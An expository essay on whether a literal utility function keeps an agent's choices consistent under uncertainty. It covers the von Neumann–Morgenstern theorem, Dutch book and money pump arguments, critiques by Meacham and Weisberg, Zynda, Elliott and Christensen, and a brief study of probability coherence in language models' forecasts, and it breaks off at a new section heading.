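# Does having a utility function keep an agent's choices under uncertainty consistent? Dutch books, money pumps and preference reversals

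## What it means to take a utility function literally

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Most versions of the theory contain a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that measures how good it is for the agent. Some people take these numbers literally. They think an agent really values each outcome to a definite degree, and that its preferences come from those degrees. If such an agent always chooses the outcome with the higher number, its choices will be consistent when it knows what each action will bring, because numbers are ordered. It is much less clear that its choices will be consistent under uncertainty, when it does not know which outcome an action will bring.

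### Gambles and the expected utility rule

An outcome is whatever the agent ends up with, described fully enough to include everything it cares about. A gamble is an option that can lead to different outcomes depending on facts outside the agent's control, such as buying a lottery ticket or moving to a new city. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which require someone who is 0.3 confident of rain to be 0.7 confident of no rain.

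The expected utility rule combines these ingredients. To value a gamble, multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, applies it to someone who is wondering whether to spend a year living on a boat and who is unsure whether the boat is seaworthy:

| | Seaworthy (credence 0.5) | Not seaworthy (credence 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
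| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay at home | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The boat's expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so by this rule the boat is the better choice. In symbols, the expected utility of an act A is EU(A) = Σ p(S) · u(A, S), where the sum runs over the possible states S of the world, p(S) is the credence in S, and u(A, S) is the utility of A's outcome in S.

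The utilities in the table do not determine the choice by themselves. If the same person has a credence of only 0.4 that the boat is sound, its expected utility falls to 92, so she should stay at home. A very cautious person, who judges every option by its worst result, could agree with her about how good each outcome is and still stay at home unless certain that the boat was sound, because 20 is worse than 100.

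### Two readings of utility

The first version of the rule used money. In a 1654 letter to Pierre Fermat, Blaise Pascal valued a gambler's stake at its average payout. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer replaced money with utility, arguing that an extra coin brings less satisfaction to someone who already has many. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took utility to be pleasure and the absence of pain. This is a poor account of rational choice because it makes anyone who gives up some pleasure for another person's sake irrational. Modern writers in this tradition usually take utility to be the strength of an agent's desires, which can include desires for other people's happiness.

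On the literal reading, utilities are real quantities that exist prior to the agent's preferences between gambles and partly explain them. Philosophers call this view realism about utility. "Fundamentalist" is an informal label for it, not an established term. Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 theory is one of the standard versions of decision theory, interpreted utilities as degrees of desire.

On the constructed reading, a utility function only summarises preferences that are already consistent. According to Thoma, Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is the classic treatment of choice under uncertainty, presented his theory this way, and the philosophers James Dreier and David Velleman have defended the view. On this view, an agent with inconsistent preferences has no utility function, so the advice to maximise expected utility cannot apply to it.

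Functionalists, whom Buchak mentions in *Decision Theory*, take a middle position. They hold that utility is psychologically real but consists at least partly in the role it plays in the agent's preferences, so they cannot treat it as wholly independent of the preferences it helps to explain. The literal reading is stronger. It holds that utilities exist before preferences, which makes a utility function look like a guarantee of consistent choices.

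Economists have a parallel dispute. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences, beliefs and other mental states in social science are only constructs for redescribing behaviour, and mentalism as the view that they are real phenomena on a par with electrons. They count Vilfredo Pareto, Paul Samuelson and Milton Friedman as behaviourists, along with Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for "mindless economics" in 2008. Dietrich and List are mentalists, and their main objection is that behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, use pots and pans as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived.

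The two disputes are partly independent. A mentalist can hold that preferences are real judgements in the agent's head and that the utility numbers only summarise them. This combination is common enough, since most philosophers of decision regard preference as a judgement that explains choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). So refuting behaviourism is not enough to establish the literal reading.

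### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Early in the twentieth century Pareto and others, known as ordinalists, doubted that utility numbers meant anything beyond an order. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, but so do 100, 0 and −8. This was a real difficulty for the expected utility rule, because the order of the outcomes doesn't always determine which gamble has the higher average. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. If the best outcome is renumbered 10 instead of 5, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5.

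Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, derived utilities from preferences between gambles as well as between sure things. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok's utility must be 3/4. If Amsterdam has a utility of 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok's must be 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but her preferences fix the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities.

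This procedure assumes that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, describes it as applying the rule "backwards", from choices to utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow this procedure. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ~ B means that the agent is indifferent between them, and {pA, (1−p)C} is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C may be outcomes or lotteries.

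| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Whoever ranks A at least as high as B, and B as high as C, ranks A as high as C. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | Some mixture of the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the one in between. | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B for some p |
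| Independence | A preference between two options survives mixing both with the same third option in the same proportion. | If A ≽ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≽ {pB, (1−p)C} for every C and p |

A further assumption is that the agent cares only about the overall probability of each prize, not about how many stages the lottery has. Some authors list this as a fifth axiom, called Reduction.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of u. Any other function whose expected value gives the same ranking has the form a·u + b with a positive, so it differs from u only in its unit and its zero.

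The proof replaces each prize with an equally good mixture of the best and worst prizes, which Continuity guarantees exists. Independence allows this replacement inside any lottery, and Reduction simplifies the result to a single chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise. For the holidaymaker, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam becomes a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. Lotteries then differ only in their chance of the best prize, which is their expected utility.

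All of the axioms can be disputed. Completeness implies that a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, which is not obvious. Many people think that no chance of dying, however small, is worth accepting for ten dollars. This view contradicts Continuity, though the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence is the most contested axiom because many people make and defend the Allais choices, which violate it.

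For the literal reading, though, the theorem's direction matters most. It starts from preferences between lotteries that satisfy the axioms and derives a utility function, so it doesn't show that every agent with a utility function has such preferences. The converse also holds, but it assumes that the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility. It doesn't cover an agent who has utilities but ranks lotteries by some other method.

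### The protective claim

The hope that utility functions keep an agent out of trouble is widespread but rarely argued for at length. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, is typical. It mainly argues that utility functions describe people badly, but it says in passing that they are "a good tool for building agents that are immune to Dutch book tricks". One reader asked why, if people have no utility functions, nobody on the forum had grown rich by making Dutch books against them, and answered that most people turn down clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick.

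A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had or could have kept, minus a payment. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. It starts with A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then gives up C and a dollar to get A back. A preference reversal is an inconsistency in which the agent chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one it rejected. Unlike a Dutch book or a money pump, it need not cost anyone anything.

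The protective claim is partly true. If an agent assigns a utility to each sure outcome and always prefers the higher utility, its preferences among those outcomes cannot form a cycle. The money pump just described would require B's utility to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's, which is impossible. But a Dutch book consists of bets, and how an agent values a bet also depends on its credences and on how it combines them with utilities.

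A commenter on another forum post, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, raised this objection to people who use von Neumann and Morgenstern's (VNM) theorem to argue that a utility function protects an agent from sure losses. "VNM is not really a coherence theorem," the commenter wrote, because it assumes known, objective probabilities and doesn't explain why an agent should have probabilities at all. An agent that violates Independence may pay to throw a switch and then pay again to throw it back, but the commenter counts this as a sure loss only if the stated probabilities are correct. The commenter thinks a real defence of expected utility should come from theorems that also derive the probabilities, such as Dutch book theorems.

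Another reader replied that a few trustworthy coins are enough to measure an agent's credence in anything. If an agent prefers A to B, and is indifferent between a 60 per cent chance of A (with B otherwise) and a bet that gives A if X is true and B if not, its credence in X must be 0.6.

The reply shows how to find out an agent's credences but gives no reason to expect them to be coherent. The same test on "not X" might give 0.6 again. The axioms don't rule this out, because they cover only lotteries whose probabilities are given. Thoma agrees that the theorem takes probabilities as given, but adds that they need not be objective and can be the agent's own credences, provided those are already known. Savage's theorem removes this limitation by deriving both a utility function and coherent credences from preferences between acts whose results depend on the state of the world. But it still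 starts from consistent preferences, so it is no more useful than the earlier theorem to someone who has only the utilities.

### Looking like a maximiser and being one

The theorem might seem to support maximising expected utility even when utilities are taken literally. Rational preferences satisfy its axioms, and anyone whose preferences satisfy them is an expected utility maximiser. On this argument, rational agents maximise expected utility, so someone who takes her utility function literally and wants to be rational should maximise the expectation of her real utilities.

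Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, reject the middle step, from being describable as an expected utility maximiser to being one. The theorem shows only that such an agent can be described that way. One can also describe a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but that does not show that there is a teller inside. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and that he then exchanges his credences and utilities for Moriarty's while keeping his old preferences. He no longer maximises expected utility, but the theorem assigns him the same credence and utility functions as before, because it uses only his preferences. In another example, Jones wants above all to drink the glass of old whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. A possible expected utility maximiser with puritanical desires would behave the same way, so if rationality required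 only fitting the description, Jones would count as rational.

Suppose an agent has real utilities of 0, 36 and 100 for three outcomes, and ranks gambles by the average of the square roots of the utilities. Offered the middle outcome for certain or an even chance of the other two, it takes the sure thing, which scores 6 against the gamble's 5, although by its real utilities the gamble is worth 50 and the sure thing 36. This agent satisfies all the axioms because its preferences maximise the expectation of a function, the square root of its utility, but it doesn't maximise the expectation of its own utility. Buchak distinguishes the norm "given your utility function, maximise its expectation" from the norm "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise", and only the second is equivalent to the axioms. The square-root agent is consistent because of the pattern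 of its preferences, which could have been the same with almost any real utilities.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that closing the gap requires the further premise that if an agent's preferences fit a unique pair of credence and utility functions, then those functions are the agent's actual credences and utilities. They call this premise Representation Accuracy. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same premise explicit in its version of the argument. Meacham and Weisberg think the premise faces a dilemma.

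As a claim about psychology, the premise has no support. Real people's preferences violate the axioms, so nobody has observed the agents it describes, and such agents could be built in many ways. Lyle Zynda, for instance, has described one whose beliefs violate the laws of probability but whose preferences match those of a perfect maximiser. The premise is true by definition if "utility" simply means whatever function the theorem supplies, but then everyone who has utilities maximises their expectation automatically, and telling people to do so is no advice. The weaker conclusion that a rational agent should act as if it maximised expected utility doesn't help either, because it only repeats the first premise, that the agent's preferences should satisfy the axioms.

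The best reply on behalf of the theorem is that measuring anything we can't observe directly requires an assumption about how it relates to things we can observe. We can read temperature from a mercury thermometer, for example, only by assuming that mercury expands as it warms. That seems right as a defence of the method. But if we assume the expected utility rule to infer a person's utilities from their choices, we can't then use those utilities to show that the person ought to choose by that rule.

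On the constructed reading, the protective claim is true but nearly trivial, because having a utility function just means having consistent preferences between gambles. The claim is substantive on the literal reading, but the theorem does not establish it.

People who take a utility function literally can still argue directly for the expected utility rule. An old argument is that repeated gambles average out to their expected value in the long run, but that is little help to someone who will live on a boat only once. Thoma describes a more recent argument from Richard Pettigrew. If utility captures everything an agent cares about, he argues, an uncertain agent should be guided by its best estimate of how much utility an act will bring. Bruno de Finetti proved that for any estimate formed by some other weighting, there is an expected value that is closer to the truth however things turn out.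 This argument is serious, but it assumes that a person should treat an option as if it were worth her best estimate of its utility. A cautious person who stays off the boat because of the worst case is likely to deny that assumption.

### Four points of failure

Buchak suggests that consistency in decision theory has three parts: consistent desires, consistent beliefs, and a consistent way of connecting the two to preferences. They are formally separable, since weaker sets of axioms can secure one without the others. A literal utility function secures only the consistency of desires. The boat example can illustrate this with all four utilities in the table unchanged.

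The sailor's utilities do not guarantee that her credences are coherent. However much she would enjoy the Caribbean, she might be 0.6 confident that the boat is seaworthy and 0.6 confident that it is not. Her utilities also do not determine how she should revise her credences after a surveyor has looked at the hull.

Even if an agent's credences are coherent, the rule she uses to combine them with her utilities can fail. She might choose whichever option is more likely to turn out better, ignoring how much better, or give the worst case more weight than its probability.

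An agent might also apply the expected utility rule badly. Most people face many gambles at once, and the results add up. Someone who evaluates each gamble separately can end up with a combination that is worse than another she could have chosen, even though each choice, taken alone, follows the rule.

Finally, the theorem as stated above covers a finite set of outcomes, so expected utilities are always finite. If there are infinitely many outcomes and their utilities have no upper limit, a gamble can have infinite expected utility even though each possible result has finite utility. An agent who follows the rule will then value the gamble above every prize it could yield.

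## Betting prices that do not add up

Incoherent credences are the simplest way for an agent with a perfectly good utility function to lose money. Suppose an agent values each extra dollar at one unit of utility, regardless of its wealth or the weather. It is 0.6 confident that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 confident that it will not. A bookmaker offers it one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it stays dry. The agent multiplies each prize by its credence and pays 60 cents for each ticket. It spends $1.20 in total, but exactly one ticket will pay, so it loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

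The problem is in the prices this agent puts on the tickets, not in its utility function. The function ranks $1.20 above $1, and the agent would refuse to swap $1.20 for $1 if someone proposed it openly.

### The theorem of Ramsey and de Finetti

Frank Ramsey mentioned such bets in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926), and Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on them in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the theorem in de Finetti's form. The buyer of a bet on a proposition H pays a price qS, then receives the stake S if H is true.

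| H | Buyer's net payoff |
|---|---|
| True | S − qS |
| False | −qS |

The betting quotient q is the price of a bet as a fraction of its stake. The argument assumes that an agent is willing to either buy or sell a bet on H when the quotient equals its credence in H. According to the theorem, if an agent's quotients violate any law of probability, some set of bets at those quotients loses the agent money overall whatever happens. For each law, the proof shows which bets a bookmaker can make to exploit a violation. Q(H) denotes the agent's quotient for H, and every stake is $1.

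Probabilities cannot be negative. Suppose Q(H) is −0.1. The bookmaker buys the ticket on H from the agent at that price, so the agent pays the bookmaker 10 cents to take it. The agent loses 10 cents if H is false and $1.10 if H is true.

A proposition that must be true has probability 1. If the agent's quotient for it is 0.9, the bookmaker buys the ticket from the agent for 90 cents and is sure to collect $1. If the quotient is 1.1, the bookmaker sells the agent the ticket for $1.10 and is sure to pay back only $1.

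If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose an agent's quotient is 0.3 for horse A winning a race, 0.3 for horse B winning, and only 0.5 for "A or B wins". The bookmaker sells the agent one ticket on A and one on B, and buys a ticket on "A or B wins" from the agent.

| Winner | Ticket on A, cost 0.30 | Ticket on B, cost 0.30 | Joint ticket, sold for 0.50 | Agent's total |
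|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse A | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Horse B | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Another horse | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

The total in every row is Q(A or B) − Q(A) − Q(B). If Q(A or B) is too high instead of too low, the bookmaker reverses all three bets.

The rain tickets are an example of this. If the agent prices a ticket on "rain or no rain" at $1, its prices violate additivity. If it prices that ticket at $1.20, its prices add up, but it is paying $1.20 for a certain $1. A bookmaker who can choose the stakes can turn even a tiny discrepancy into a large loss for the agent.

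### When coherent prices are safe

The threat of a sure loss is a reason to have coherent prices only if coherent prices avoid it. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955 that they do. If an agent's quotients obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. Each bet has an expected value of zero when the quotients are used as probabilities. Expected values add, so any finite set of these bets also has an expected value of zero. A set that lost in every case would have a negative expected value, so none of these sets can do so.

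This protection depends on what counts as a proposition that "must be true". If the law covers only the truths of elementary logic, an agent can obey it and still be sure to lose by betting against "nothing is both red and green all over". If the law covers every necessary truth, the agent can still underprice an ordinary fact that somebody knows. One response is to count a loss as sure only if it doesn't depend on contingent facts.

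The protection is also limited to finitely many bets at prices the agent holds at one time. A coherent agent can still face a Dutch book made of infinitely many bets, or one that exploits the way it revises its credences.

An agent that is open to a sure loss may never suffer one, because it can refuse to bet and may never meet a bookmaker who knows its credences. Alan Hájek has pointed out that it could also profit. If someone buys both rain tickets from the agent at 60 cents each, the agent takes in $1.20 and pays out $1. Hájek calls the corresponding argument for being incoherent a "Czech book" argument.

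Hájek's own solution assumes that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will then buy both rain tickets at 40 cents each and make a sure profit of 20 cents. So coherent agents can have sure gains too, but only incoherent agents accept sure losses. This removes the symmetry, though it doesn't show that a remote possibility of loss makes anyone irrational.

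### From credence to price

The theorem is about prices, and it applies to credences only if an agent prices a ticket at the prize multiplied by its credence that the ticket will win. The expected utility rule does not guarantee this, because it gives more than one price for a ticket when the agent's credences are incoherent.

We can evaluate the rain ticket, priced at 60 cents, as we did the boat decision, with one column for each state of the world. The agent gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 cents if it stays dry, and its credence in each is 0.6. The expected value is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.60 = −0.12, so the agent should refuse the ticket. By this calculation it should pay at most 50 cents for each ticket, and at that price the two tickets together cost exactly what they return. The agent no longer faces a sure loss, although its credences are still incoherent.

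The agent pays 60 cents only if it treats the price as a certain payment and applies its credence to the prize alone. This amounts to giving dry weather a weight of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 instead of the agent's actual credence of 0.6. Brian Hedden pointed out this assumption in 2013. The standard argument values bets by an expectation rule that presupposes that credences in H and not-H sum to 1, which is a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

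The rain agent's valuations are still inconsistent even if nobody can take its money. It values a guaranteed dollar at $1, but if someone describes the same dollar as "a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it doesn't", its rule gives $0.60 + $0.60 = $1.20. Ramsey had this kind of defect in mind when he wrote that the choices of someone with incoherent credences would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he called absurd.

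Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, builds on that remark, following Brian Skyrms. He argues that the betting story dramatizes a defect the agent already has, which he calls divided-mind inconsistency. An agent has this defect when it evaluates the same thing in two different ways at the same time and those evaluations guide its choices. The bookmaker exploits this by selling the agent something at the higher of its two prices and buying it back at the lower. Armendt thinks that objections about the scarcity of clever bookmakers apply only to the story, not to the defect. He doesn't regard every such agent as foolish, since the inconsistency may be minor or something else may matter more.

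This explains what is wrong with the rain agent better than any prediction that it will go broke, but it doesn't fit every case of incoherence. Someone who doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be only 0.8 confident that it is true. Her credence is incoherent on the strictest version of the probability laws, because the theorem is a necessary truth, but she needn't have evaluated anything twice. Given her evidence, 0.8 may also be more reasonable than certainty.

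### A package and the sum of its parts

The Dutch book argument for additivity also assumes that an agent who accepts each bet separately will accept them all together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which this fails. A man has four dollars and needs two for the bus home. He is offered two bets, each of which risks two dollars for a chance of winning enough to buy a newspaper for the ride. He would happily take either bet but not both, because he might lose both and have to walk.

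Henry Kyburg raised this objection in 1978, and Frederic Schick developed it in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986). Suppose the rain agent values each ticket at 60 cents on its own but the pair at $1. It will buy either ticket for 60 cents but then refuse to buy the other at that price. It never gives two values to the same thing, because buying a ticket alone and adding it to its opposite are different purchases. To show that this agent is inconsistent, one must first show that the pair should be worth the sum of the two tickets' separate values.

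A natural reply is to price and pay the bets in utility instead of money. The man at the bus stop refuses the second bet because his last two dollars are worth far more to him than the first two. If the bookmaker had to charge the same amount of utility for each bet, the second would cost fewer dollars. This reply suits the literal reading especially well, because if utilities are real quantities, one can at least imagine bets that pay in them. On the constructed reading, an agent with inconsistent preferences has no utility function, so its bets can't be paid in utility.

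But this has two difficulties. Nobody can hand over utility directly, so the bookmaker would need goods that happen to measure it. And a utility function assigns numbers to complete outcomes, so the number for a combination need not be the sum of the numbers for its parts. Someone may care a great deal about having a pair of shoes and hardly at all about having one shoe. So even with a literal utility function, it takes a further assumption to make the values of separate bets add up.

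Armendt calls this assumption value-independence and says that an important criticism of it survives his reinterpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replies that the assumption generally holds and is appropriate for the purposes of the argument. That seems fair when the only worry is running short of money, since someone with a thousand dollars in the bank can still pay her bus fare after buying a 60-cent ticket. But people also treat bets as interacting for other reasons.

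### A book without a bookmaker

Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, restate the argument to make this assumption explicit. They remove the bookmaker, because an agent facing one might wonder what the bookmaker knows or change its mind between offers, and consider only a single set of preferences. A gamble f is a list of payoffs, one for each of finitely many states, and gambles are added state by state. A book is a list of preferences, f₁ ≽ g₁, f₂ ≽ g₂ and so on, such that the f's together pay less than the g's together in every state. The agent finds each replacement of a g by an f acceptable, but making all of them is certain to leave it worse off.

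They assume that the payoffs are in units of utility, that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that every gamble has a fair price, which is a sure amount exactly as good as the gamble. They then prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- The agent ranks gambles by their expected value for some set of probabilities, and there is only one such set.
- No book exists.
- The agent prefers a gamble that pays more in every state, and its preferences are additive, which means that if f ≽ g then f + h ≽ g + h for every gamble h.

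An agent without additive preferences is open to a book. Suppose it finds f at least as good as g but strictly prefers g + h to f + h. Let x be the fair price of g + h and y the fair price of f + h. Then x must be greater than y, since an agent that preferred a smaller sure sum to a larger one would already be open to a book. At these prices, the agent is willing to take f over g, g + h over x, and y over f + h. The options it takes add up to f + g + h + y, and the ones it gives up add up to f + g + h + x. The difference is y − x, which is a loss in every state.

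De Finetti emphasised the preference for larger payoffs, but Diecidue and Wakker, like Schick, think additivity is the essence of the argument. The theorem supports this view, since preferring more in every state is hard to dispute and anyone who wants to resist the conclusion will probably reject additivity instead. Diecidue and Wakker consider additivity reasonable for moderate stakes, because receiving h hardly changes what the agent needs.

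Diecidue and Wakker's examples show that we might judge agents who are open to a Dutch book very differently. In one example, a roulette player can bet a dollar on any of 37 numbers. Each bet makes a net profit of $35 if its number comes up and loses the dollar otherwise. He prefers each bet to not betting, but if he places all 37, he wins $35 on one number and loses $36 on the others, a certain loss of a dollar. They regard this as irrational.

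It is less clear that anything is wrong with someone who prefers a certain $9 to a bet that pays $20 if a coin lands heads, and also prefers a certain $9 to a bet that pays $20 if the same toss lands tails. She is open to a Dutch book too, because if she holds both bets and trades each for $9, she gives up a certain $20 for a certain $18. But she can reply that either bet alone might leave her with nothing, while the two together guarantee $20. Her credences in heads and tails may still be a coherent 0.5 each.

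The same thing happens in an example from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains red and black balls in equal numbers, and another contains them in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on black from the known urn than from the unknown one, and likewise for red, even if the unknown urn paid very slightly more. Together, a $1 bet on each colour from the known urn pays a certain $1. The same pair of bets on the unknown urn would have paid slightly more for certain, so these preferences also form a book.

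Diecidue and Wakker therefore consider a weaker requirement, which forbids only those books whose gambles are all comonotonic. Gambles are comonotonic if no state is better than another for one gamble and worse for a second. The coin gambles are not comonotonic, because heads is the good result for one and the bad result for the other. Under the weaker requirement, the agent needs only a capacity W instead of probabilities that add. A capacity is a function that assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and never assigns less to an event than to a part of it.

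Such an agent ranks the outcomes of a gamble from best to worst. Each outcome's weight is W of doing at least that well, minus W of doing strictly better. To value the gamble, the agent multiplies each outcome by its weight and adds the results. Diecidue and Wakker prove that, under the same background assumptions, agents avoid comonotonic books if and only if they value gambles this way.

On this view, the rain agent need not be confused. Suppose W is 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather. Each ticket alone is worth 60 cents, because winning has a weight of 0.6. The pair is worth $1, because it pays $1 whether or not it rains. After buying the rain ticket for 60 cents, the agent therefore won't pay another 60 cents for the dry one. It loses 20 cents only if it prices the second ticket while ignoring the first, which is a mistake in combining decisions rather than in judging the weather.

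Whether the agent's preferences are rational is a separate question. Diecidue and Wakker consider the weaker requirement useful mainly for describing how people choose, not for saying how they ought to choose.

### When a dollar is worth more in the rain

So far a dollar has had the same utility in every state. Now suppose the agent will need a taxi if it rains, so that a dollar is worth 3 units of utility in the rain and 2 in dry weather. Its credences in rain and dry weather are coherent, at 0.5 each. If it buys the rain ticket for 60 cents, it gains 40 cents in the rain, worth 1.2 units, and loses 60 cents in dry weather, also worth 1.2 units. So 60 cents is its fair price for the rain ticket. By the same reasoning, its fair price for the dry ticket is 40 cents.

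These prices sum to $1, and no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against them. But anyone who took them for credences would wrongly conclude that the agent was 0.6 confident of rain. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane discussed the problem in their 1990 paper "When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief".

Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the general method. The expected utility rule uses credences and utilities only as products, so increasing an agent's credence in a state and reducing all its utilities in that state in proportion changes no preference. The taxi agent behaves exactly like one that is 0.6 confident of rain and values a dollar at 2.5 units in any weather.

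On the constructed reading, no further fact settles which description is correct. On the literal reading, there is such a fact, because an agent who expects rain more strongly is different from one who needs money more when it rains. But on that reading, betting prices can't reveal credences unless we already know how utility varies between states. An agent's prices could be coherent because its credences are, or because its utilities happen to offset incoherent credences.

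### The numbers in the head

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, also redescribes an agent without changing its preferences. He argues that preferences that fit the usual theory also fit beliefs that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume the expected utility rule.

Suppose an agent has ordinary credences p, and each is replaced with b = 9p + 1. Impossible propositions then have a value of 1 and certain ones a value of 10. If the agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, each has a value of 5.5. These sum to 11 rather than 10, so b isn't additive. The expected utility rule is also replaced with one that multiplies b by the utility of the outcome for each event, subtracts that utility, and adds up the results. Because b × u − u = 9p × u, the new total is always nine times the old expected utility, so the options keep the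 same ranking.

A ticket that pays one unit of utility if it rains has a value of 5.5 − 1 = 4.5 under the new rule, and a sure unit has a value of 10 − 1 = 9. Since 4.5 is half of 9, the agent will pay half a unit for the ticket, like anyone with a credence of 0.5. It will pay the same for the dry ticket, so no bookmaker can exploit it, although its numbers violate the laws of probability. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 that calculated state by state was also safe. Whether someone can make a book against an agent depends on its preferences between bets, and its numbers matter only through the rule that turns them into those preferences.

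Someone might infer that credences have no definite size, or even that they are only a way of describing preferences. Zynda suggested that if we count as real only what all such descriptions share, we are left with just an ordering of propositions by how believable they are. Elliott thinks this goes too far and compares credences with lengths. We usually measure length on a scale where the lengths of two planks laid end to end add. But we could record a plank's length as 10 raised to its length in metres. Planks of two and three metres would then be 100 and 1,000, and laid end to end they would be 100,000, so the numbers would multiply. Changing the scale would not change the planks or make their lengths any less real.

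On Elliott's view, Zynda's agent likewise has ordinary credences in unusual notation. His test is whether we can translate an agent's credences and utilities separately, always replacing a given number with the same new number, while preserving every preference. Zynda's description passes, and so does one that raises 10 to the power of each credence and multiplies where the usual rule adds. The taxi agent's alternative description fails because a dollar's utility of 2.5 would have to become 3 in the rain and 2 in dry weather. Elliott can therefore say that the taxi agent's two descriptions represent different psychologies with the same preferences.

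This seems a good answer to the worry that credences are unreal, but it doesn't show that certain numbers are exploitable in themselves. An agent might record an even chance as 0.6 and have a rule that corrects for this when setting prices. The rain agent can be exploited because it records 0.6 for both rain and dry weather, then multiplies each number by the prize to get a price.

### Diagnosing a fault in belief

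Even if the loss itself doesn't make incoherence irrational, the Dutch book may be evidence of something that does. Christensen (1996) starts with the complaint that guaranteed betting losses don't seem to imply rules for rational belief, since no clever bookies know our credences and can force us to bet. He accepts the rules but defends them differently. A credence of 0.6 in rain sanctions 60 cents as a fair price for the rain ticket, whether or not the believer ever bets or even thinks about betting. Incoherent credences sanction each bet in a set as fair, but the bets can't all be fair because together they are certain to lose. Christensen thinks this reveals a fault in the beliefs, much as a contradiction does.

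Schick's objection applies here too, since bets that are fair one at a time needn't be fair together. In 2004 Christensen restricted the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He argued that if incoherent credences are defective in a simple agent, they are defective in everyone who has them. The blog post *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* argues similarly that for any incoherent person, there could be someone with the same credences who cares only about the money at stake in the transaction in front of her. She accepts a sure and avoidable loss while trying to get as much money as she can. Her desires are not at fault, so her beliefs must be, and the first person shares them.

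The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a simple agent's credences sanction bets only together with her preferences, so the argument shows a defect in the combination and can't attribute it to the beliefs alone. The same credences might be harmless in an agent with different preferences. Zynda's construction strengthens this reply, because its numbers are harmless once the decision rule changes. Christensen could answer, with Elliott, that such an agent has different beliefs in the relevant sense, but then the way credences guide choice is part of what makes them the credences they are, and the fault is not a purely logical one in belief.

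Researchers can test for Dutch books without settling this dispute. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for them in the probabilities that three language models gave for future events, using 30 groups of related forecasting questions. They placed no bets, but checked whether the answers could form a book if the model treated each probability as a fair price. When they put each question in a separate chat, they found books in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and probability law. When they put the related questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules when their earlier answers are in the same chat, but don't carry a single set of probabilities from one chat to the next.

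## Revising beliefs by a rule other than conditional probability

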